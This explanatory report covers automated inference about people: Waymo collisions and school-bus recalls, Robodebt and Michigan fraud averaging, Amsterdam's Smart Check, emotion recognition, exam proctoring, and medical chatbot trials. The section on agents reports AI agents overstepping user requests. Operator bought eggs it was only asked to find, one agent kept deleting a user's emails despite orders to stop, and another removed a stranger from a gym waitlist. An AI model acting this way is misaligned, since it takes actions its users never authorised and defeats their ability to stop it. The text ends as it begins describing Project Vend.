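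Assuming an attentive driver makes the comparison harder for Waymo, because real drivers are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The comparison also assumes that the human starts at the same speed and position as the car. Someone who had approached the school at 10 mph could not have hit the girl at 14 mph, however slowly they reacted, but many people would have been driving faster. Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many humans in school zones.

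Waymo's claim is therefore plausible for reactions, but it does not address NHTSA's question about caution. It is also the company's own estimate from its own model. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a newer study of how people avoid collisions, is not fully independent of Waymo either. Four of its contributors worked for the company, which also funded part of the research at Delft University of Technology.

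### School buses

Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken the American rule that drivers must wait when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, whether or not they can see a child. The rule protects children because it does not depend on anyone predicting what a child will do.

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do. Its cars are supposed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new software, a car that was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the lights were still flashing, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour between late September and mid-November, and no collisions.

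Waymo updated the software in all its cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled the 3,067 vehicles affected. It said that they now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred in November after the update, as reported in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

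A later incident in Austin had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so Waymo may be right that people often break this rule.

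On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). It covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. In one violation, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

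Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That may reflect a real improvement, but citations are only a proxy for violations, because someone has to record the incident and decide to act on it. Schools are also closed for part of that period.

This is primarily a failure to obey a rule, and not clearly a failure to predict people. A faulty prediction set off the behaviour that led to the recall, but it concerned the bus and other priority vehicles, and it should not have mattered because the car already had sufficient reason to stay where it was. In Waymo's software, a guess about blocking traffic overrode that reason. The fix changed that priority. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the incidents that followed.

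### The record over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes that caused serious injury or death. Its cars had about three, or 95% fewer. They had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers. The Santa Monica collision happened during this period, so it should be one of the seven.

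The Waymo figures come from crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. For human drivers, Waymo uses police records and estimates of miles driven on similar roads in the same areas, excluding freeways. It weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since a mile in a dense centre is riskier than one in a quiet suburb.

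Police never hear about many crashes by human drivers, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers with this correction, and would still have had about 74% fewer without it. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries.

Waymo analysed its own record, but it based its methods on peer-reviewed papers and publishes the data so others can repeat the calculations. It acknowledges several limits. The human figures cannot be adjusted for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The cities in the comparison get little snow. There are still too few miles to compare deaths separately. The count of serious injuries could rise because it relies on police reports that Waymo cannot always obtain. Even if the count doubled to six, the reduction would be about 90%.

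A more basic objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and says nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone. A study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, but the study does not show how Waymo compares with careful drivers.

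The crash figures also leave out failures that injure nobody. KQED reports that many Waymos blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, and that the company had to suspend its service. The figures also omit the 12 school bus citations, because no collision occurred.

### Injuries depend on more than prediction

The record is strong evidence that driverless cars can share city streets with unpredictable people and injure far fewer of them than human drivers do. It covers only Waymo in five areas, and it does not show that Waymo's software predicts people especially well. A car that keeps to the speed limit, watches in every direction and brakes within a fraction of a second can make more wrong predictions without injuring anyone than a car that does not.

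In Santa Monica, the Waymo hit the girl, but it was moving slowly and braked hard, and she walked away. In Tempe, Uber's car was travelling at 44 mph, waited a second before responding and had its backup brakes switched off, so its wrong predictions were fatal. Uber was testing a prototype in 2018 and Waymo was running a commercial service in 2026, so the comparison is better evidence of which safeguards matter than of which company is better at prediction.

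A system can also have a low average failure rate and still fail repeatedly in one kind of place. In late 2025, Waymo's cars were driving roughly two million miles a week, by NHTSA's estimate. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or about one per million miles. That is too rare to stand out in a general test drive, but it happened where children were getting on and off buses. An evaluation has to test such places separately, and again after updates, because a software fault can affect many more cars than one human driver's misreading of a school bus. Waymo's August release put the same fault in its whole driverless fleet.

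## What happens when systems infer fraud, dishonesty or emotion from indirect signs?

A self-driving car can check its prediction of a pedestrian's path by measuring her position again half a second later. A welfare agency that suspects someone of hiding income has no comparable check, because it cannot observe dishonesty and has to infer it from something it can record, such as a mismatch between two databases. Whether the inference works depends on construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale has high construct validity for weight but low construct validity for fitness, and making it more accurate would not make it a better measure of fitness.

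### Robodebt's average fortnight

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used tax records to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme became known as Robodebt, although its central calculation was a division and, as Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* points out, it did not use artificial intelligence.

Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so that people who lost work would get help when they needed it. Tax records gave only a total for a longer period, often a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, then compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the software inferred that the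 person had under-reported, and the government demanded repayment unless the person could show otherwise.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. The software calculates:

average income = (13 × A$2,000 + 13 × A$0) / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

It therefore counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits, or A$13,000 in total, although she earned nothing then. If, for simplicity, her benefit should fall by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by A$450 each time, which makes a debt of A$5,850 before the scheme's 10% penalty. The average also understates what she earned while she was working, but this does not reduce the debt because she was not claiming benefits then.

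The annual total in this example is correct, but it has poor construct validity as a measure of fortnightly income unless the person earned the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed government data for the later inquiry, writes in Austaxpolicy that this was rare. Among benefit recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable over the year ranged from under 3% on youth payments to between 5% and 10% on parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

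Deanna Amato's history was much like the worked example. She worked full-time for the first half of the tax year, then became a student and claimed a student benefit. The software averaged her wages over the whole year. Her court case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful.

### Silence as evidence

Officials defended averaging as a last resort for cases where people had not supplied better information. The scheme therefore also assumed that anyone the software wrongly suspected would reply and prove their earnings. The overview by a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, gives many reasons why honest people did not clear their names (reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023).

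Some letters went to addresses that people had left years before. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme included questions about earnings from up to five years earlier, and some employers had since closed. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website, although many recipients could not manage an online system. Others logged in and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, but nothing warned them that the software would then average it.

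In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have seen that averaging would be the usual outcome rather than a last resort. Someone who didn't reply might have accepted the debt, but they might equally have moved house.

For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax and benefit records but treated a mismatch only as a reason to look into a case. Each year, staff selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment, contacted the people concerned and, if necessary, asked their employers for more precise figures. A weak proxy can be good enough for deciding whom to ask, but Robodebt used it as proof of overpayment.

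### What officials knew

Before the scheme began, the department had evidence that averaging was not a reliable way to calculate debts. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure counts any difference, however small, so it does not show how many people owed nothing.

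Lawyers in a second department, responsible for welfare policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. An official there strongly advised against the proposal in January 2015. The department developing the scheme responded by removing the references to averaging. The version ministers approved in March 2015 stated that the government would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments.

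The online system went into full use in September 2016. Nobody had properly evaluated the pilots or tested the screens with the people who would have to use them. After widespread public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for ministers. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

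A better test would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because officials already had damning test results. The scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of income averaging were unlawful.

By that time, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that it had traumatised people on the off-chance that they owed money. Officials had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Lawsuits have instead brought the government's costs to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt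 victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions behind such schemes and the data supporting them. It also recommended that the government make the rules in its software available to independent experts. An expert reading those rules would not have needed anyone's records to object to the division of annual income by 26.

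### Michigan's fraud findings

The US state of Michigan made a similar mistake at about the same time. Between October 2013 and August 2015, software called MiDAS identified people it suspected of cheating on their unemployment benefits, and in most cases it also made the decision. In late 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a check of some of these cases had found the software wrong 93% of the time. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) put the count at 20,965 wrong findings out of 22,427.

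The state then reviewed the remaining cases in which people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results:

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

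If the review was right, about 15% of the findings the software made on its own were correct. Across both groups, the state reversed roughly 70% of the findings. Investigators may have prevented some errors, but the software may also have sent them a different kind of case, so the table does not show how much they helped.

Most people whose fraud findings the state reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. This is a failure of construct validity. Accounts can show an overpayment, but fraud depends on intent, and someone who misunderstands a form can cause the same overpayment as someone who lies on it.

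Michigan also averaged wages, spreading them over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have done both at once. Averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in an interim review of cases that staff had handled, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). A fault in importing data added to the problem. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* indicate that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

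Some people who had cheated may have benefited from the reversals, because the agency reversed cases that relied on averages unless an employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often did not cooperate. The review covered only people the software had flagged, so it cannot show how much fraud the software missed. The state stopped letting software decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, and two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

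### A good detector and a rare offence

Even a tool with good construct validity will mostly flag honest people if cheating is rare enough. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 claimants cheat, and that a tool catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 cheats and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest claimants:

precision = 1,600 / (1,600 + 4,900) = 24.6%

The tool flags 6,500 people, and about a quarter of them are cheats. To raise its precision to 50% without missing more cheats, the developers would have to cut the share of honest people it flags from 5% to about 1.6%. A precision of 90% would require a share below 0.2%. A tool that flagged nobody would be more accurate, classifying 98% of people correctly compared with 94.7% for this one.

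The tool can still be useful, because an agency that checked the people it flags would find about 25 cheats in every 100 checks, compared with two if it checked people at random. Wrongly flagging honest people may be acceptable if a flag leads a caseworker to ask for a missing payslip, but if it automatically produces a debt notice, 4,900 honest people receive one.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fraud detection tool without these faults. The city had good reason to be careful, because Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The scandal brought down the national government in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's tool, Smart Check, which gave each new welfare application a risk score.

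Caseworkers were already choosing which applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped that Smart Check would send fewer people to investigators and find a larger share of the applications with errors.

The developers chose a type of model that let staff see how it produced a score. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits. It left out gender, age and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, when the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it needed investigation, another investigated it and a third made the decision.

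The city also consulted its data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and a committee of benefit recipients and advocates called the Participation Council. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables but still opposed the project. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Smart Check also had a construct validity problem. Its developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy". The city admitted that staff could interpret this label in different ways, as the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found when it analysed the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that more than half of the training cases had the label, but caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in practice.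 The training records also contained outcomes only for people the city had chosen to investigate.

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city then compared groups by the share of all their members whom the model had wrongly flagged. Results for the original model show how much depends on this choice of measure:

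| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely than Dutch applicants to face a needless investigation, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. This was possible because the model flagged non-Dutch applicants much more often. The city chose to equalise the share of applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted needless investigations to burden every group equally. When the true rate of errors in applications differs between groups, narrowing one of these gaps tends to widen another.

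To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Among people with non-Western nationalities, they gave less weight to cases that had warranted investigation and more to cases that had not. They did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. The gap almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

In 2023, the city tried Smart Check for a few months on nearly 1,600 live applications. It sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

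Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging was too low, which would fit the unusually high share of suspicious cases in the training data. The city could have raised the threshold, but this would not necessarily have removed the new bias. That bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for part of it because there were so few applications.

The project's manager wanted about another year to improve the model, but the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023, after the city had spent an estimated €500,000 on development. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, even though the city's own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. A former developer of the model has criticised the decision because it did not end unfair treatment. The decision did prevent the city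 from expanding a tool that had failed at its main task, which the city learned only by trying the tool on live applications.

### Reading emotion from faces

An investigator can check a fraud score against payslips. Software that infers emotion from a face is harder to check, because the best evidence of what someone feels is usually what they say, and they may be mistaken or lying.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on whether faces reveal six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It examined whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether they make it only then, and whether the pattern holds across cultures. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they often express anger in other ways, and they also scowl when concentrating. The review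 concluded that software can detect a scowl but cannot confidently infer anger from it.

A scowl is even weaker evidence of anger when anger is rare. Suppose an employee is angry in 50 out of 1,000 moments at work, and scowls in 15 of those and in 5% of the other 950. That makes about 63 scowls, of which 15, or 24%, come from anger. If a camera system detected every scowl perfectly and labelled each one as anger, about three in four of those labels would be wrong.

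Cowen, Sauter and colleagues replied in *Mapping the Passions* (2019) that six emotions and six stereotyped faces are too narrow a test, and that people distinguish dozens of emotions by combining the face with the voice and body. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used software to analyse six million online videos from 144 countries. They reported that particular expressions tended to accompany the same kinds of situation in different parts of the world. This is good evidence that expressions carry information on average, but it does not establish what any one person in the videos felt. The software had also learned to label expressions from the judgements of human viewers.

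People can use context to judge someone's emotions even without seeing their face. Chen and Whitney (2019), in *Tracking the affective state of unseen persons*, hid a character's face and body in video clips and asked viewers to judge the character's emotions from the rest of the scene. These viewers' judgements closely matched those of viewers who could see the character. AI models can use context too. In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) gave language models 1,280 scenarios linking events, expressions and emotions. The models agreed with people's typical answers about as well as people agreed with each other, and sometimes better.

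These experiments compare one observer's judgement with another's, and observers can agree and still be wrong about what someone feels. Whether that matters depends on the purpose. Agreement with observers is close to the right measure for a customer service program that has to notice when a message would strike most people as angry. But an employer who wants to know whether a worker is secretly unhappy needs evidence about the worker's feelings. The European Union has banned some emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

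### Watching students during exams

Exam-monitoring software uses a student's webcam, microphone and computer activity to look for signs of cheating. Depending on the product and its settings, it may flag a student who looks away from the screen, talks or leaves the room. Honest students also do these things, and some disabilities make them much more common.

Brown (2020), of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, argues in *How Automated Test Proctoring Software Discriminates Against Disabled Students* that the software can mistake the effects of a disability for signs of cheating. A student with tics may move suddenly, one with a bowel disease may need the toilet repeatedly, and a blind student's eye movements may not match what the software treats as normal. The argument is based on how the software works and what students experience. It gives a strong reason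 to expect more false positives among disabled students, but it doesn't show how many more because Brown did not measure error rates.

Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software*, found that a program used at an American university flagged students with darker skin more often. Universities could make a similar comparison for disabled students, but they would need to know which students are disabled, and some prefer not to say.

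The software can also miss real cheating. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues asked 30 computer science students to take a monitored test. They told six to cheat and five to act nervously but answer honestly. The software flagged none of the six students told to cheat, and a human reviewer caught one. The experiment was small and the students knew more about computers than most, so it does not give a general detection rate. Most students believed that monitoring would deter cheating, and it could do so even if it detected none.

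Even if the software deters cheating, it still harms students whom it wrongly flags. A university can reduce that harm by allowing extra breaks or switching off eye tracking for students who need these changes. But this protects only students who have told the university about their disability and who know before the exam which of their movements the software will flag.

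## Do AI assistants and agents understand the people they deal with?

A chatbot can ask people questions, and they can tell it what they need in their own words, whereas exam-monitoring software cannot ask a student why she looked away from the screen. This should prevent many misunderstandings, but only if people mention what matters, the chatbot asks about what they leave out, and they understand its answer.

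### The Oxford trial of medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what might be wrong with them and where to seek care. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema.

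Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios and said which healthcare service they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. Their answer about conditions counted as correct if it included any condition on a list that four other doctors had drawn up.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses.

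When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right service about as often as the chatbot users did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

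### Where the information went missing

The researchers also checked which conditions the models had mentioned in each conversation, which shows how much information disappeared at each step:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
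| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Part of the first drop came from what people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information in 16 of them. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

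Messages that differed by one small detail could get very different advice. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. One added that the headache had started suddenly, and the model correctly recommended emergency care. The other didn't mention this, and the model recommended lying down in a dark room. The models also made mistakes of their own, such as giving too much weight to an unimportant word in a message.

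The second drop was larger. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most half of the participants who saw one went on to name it. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant trusted the chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident".

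The study may somewhat exaggerate the gap in performance between the models alone and the people using them. The scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, so it favoured longer lists of conditions. Participants were also acting, and someone in real pain might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, because those participants were also acting and were scored the same way.

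### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions for a scenario that fewer than 20% of its users got right. An exam question supplies the facts needed to answer it, so it does not test whether a model can get those facts from a patient.

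The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated users, as developers of customer-service agents do in their benchmarks. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, instructed to use everyday language and not invent symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right service in 57.3%, doing better than real people on both. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one.

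The simulation was also poor at showing which scenarios people would find hard. For choosing a service, a difference of ten percentage points between scenarios in simulated patients' scores corresponded to a difference of only two to three points in people's scores. For naming a condition, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores.

### Newer models that ask questions

The Oxford trial used models from 2024, which better ones have since replaced, but even a more knowledgeable model cannot use a symptom that nobody mentions. Doctors look for such symptoms by taking a history, which means questioning the patient methodically. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

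General-purpose chatbots have tended to ask few follow-up questions. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* describes a September 2025 test with ten written cases. ChatGPT asked one follow-up question across all ten, and Gemini, Google's model, asked none. The NHS's online symptom checker asked between eight and 22 questions in each case that it did not immediately flag as an emergency. The AI systems still gave the right advice in 27 of 30 answers, because the written cases already contained the important facts.

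The best evidence that asking people questions helps comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). The Google researchers recruited 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their symptoms to a chatbot. They randomly assigned people to either a version that let them lead the conversation or one of four that drew out more information. They counted a chatbot as accurate if its top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the person reported receiving from a health professional.

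The four versions that questioned users were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead the conversation. Those that chose their own questions were right 72% of the time and those that covered standard medical questions 78%, a difference that could be due to chance. All five used Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the improvement came from the instructions, not a better model.

Some participants may have already known their diagnosis when they described their symptoms, which would have made the task easier. The study also scored the chatbot's suggestions, not what people concluded from them, so it offers a remedy for the first loss in the Oxford trial but does not test the second.

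*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach in a clinic, on a smaller scale. In Boston, 100 patients talked to a Google system called AMIE before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised their answers and invited corrections before suggesting possible diagnoses. Its list included the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who then saw a doctor or nurse, and its top suggestion was right for 55.

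Doctors who watched the conversations live never had to stop one, although they clarified or corrected something on three occasions. The study had no comparison group, and clinic staff had already filtered out emergencies. In two other cases, the conversation revealed that the patient wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for the appointment, so a system that relied on the booking record would have started from the wrong problem.

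### What patients and doctors take from the answer

One way to avoid the second loss is to have a doctor interpret the chatbot's output. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, with 2,069 patients and caregivers at two hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot alone before seeing a specialist, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without using it. The chatbot interviewed its users and wrote a report for the specialist.

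Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for people who had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. Chatbot users also rated communication with the doctor as easier (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44). People who used it alone did as well as those who had staff to help them, even though 15% of participants had no more than a primary school education. Patients, community health workers and doctors had helped design the chatbot, which ran on an older OpenAI model.

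A shorter consultation is not necessarily better, and knowing whether they had used the chatbot may have influenced people's ratings. The trial is still good evidence that a wide range of patients can give a chatbot information that doctors find useful.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked at what patients themselves gained. In this Google trial, 802 American adults prepared for a medical appointment using one of two chatbots built on the same model. One had minimal instructions, while the other asked about the person's situation, explained what to expect and drew up questions for the doctor. Afterward, 73.8% of those who used the second chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the first.

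Only about half of the conversations led to a completed survey, so these percentages may not represent everyone. Doctors also rated a sample of the conversations and preferred the structured version on average. But their ratings of individual conversations did not correlate significantly with the patients' ratings. A developer who measured only satisfaction could therefore miss conversations that doctors considered poor.

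These trials show that newer systems can interview patients well, but none repeats the Oxford comparison, in which people made their own decisions with either a chatbot or their usual sources. The trials therefore don't show whether people now make better decisions with a chatbot than without one.

There is also evidence that what other people say can sway a chatbot. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which the system recommended care within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, the odds that its advice changed were 11.7 times as high (plausible range 3.7 to 36.6) when the message said that friends or family had played down the symptoms, and the change was usually towards less urgent care.

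*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models on 17 newly written scenarios and found that the test's format affects how often models seem to fail at triage, so the exact failure rate is uncertain. But patients often repeat a relative's reassurance, and a medical chatbot needs to respond safely when they do.

### Do current models still expect people to be rational?

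Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o and other models of its generation overestimated how rationally people choose between gambles. A chatbot that treated its users as rational would respond as if they had mentioned every important symptom and would choose the best-supported suggestion. Many participants in the Oxford trial did neither, but the trial did not test whether such an assumption caused the models' mistakes.

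Studies of newer models have had mixed results. The review *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) places models' choices somewhere between human biases and economic rationality. Some of the research it covers found that models were more consistent than people when gambling, but more easily influenced by how options were presented. Bini and colleagues reduced models' biases by telling them to decide rationally.

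*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with conversational models. A standard formula for human decisions under risk predicted the reasoning models' choices considerably better than those of the leading conversational models.

All of this newer work examines what models choose for themselves, not what they expect people to do, so it cannot show whether the finding of Liu and colleagues still holds. Finding out would require repeating their prediction test on current models.

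### When an agent acts on a misunderstanding

A patient can ignore bad advice from a chatbot, but an AI agent takes actions on someone's behalf and may act on a misunderstanding before anyone can correct it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 publicly reported incidents involving chatbots and agents for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They identified 12 kinds of failure and grouped them by when they arise: during the interaction, after something has gone wrong, or over a longer period of use.

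During interactions, systems most often failed by going beyond what the person thought they had asked for, which happened in 261 incidents. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it ordered a dozen through a delivery service and charged about $31 to his card. The agent had treated a request for information as permission to buy. A version that could only report what it found would have given him a list.

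Some failures begin with an error and get worse because the person affected cannot stop or undo it. A director at Meta watched an agent start deleting her emails and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down. In another case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed someone other than its user from a waiting list and could not restore their place. That member had never used the agent, so asking its users would not have revealed the harm.

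All 12 kinds of failure occurred both when people took part in every step and when systems worked more independently. Independence mattered most for failures that people could see but had no time to stop, where the more independent systems accounted for 54 of the 60 incidents.

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts do not show how common each failure is, because the counts depend on what people notice and journalists report. The losses in the Oxford trial would rarely appear in such a collection, because someone who forgets to mention a symptom and receives poor advice may never learn that anything went wrong.

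### The shop run by Claude

Other failures develop over weeks, as people discover what an agent will agree to. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model made by Anthropic, ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with instructions to make a profit. According to Willison, in *Project Vend*, the model could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the office messaging system.

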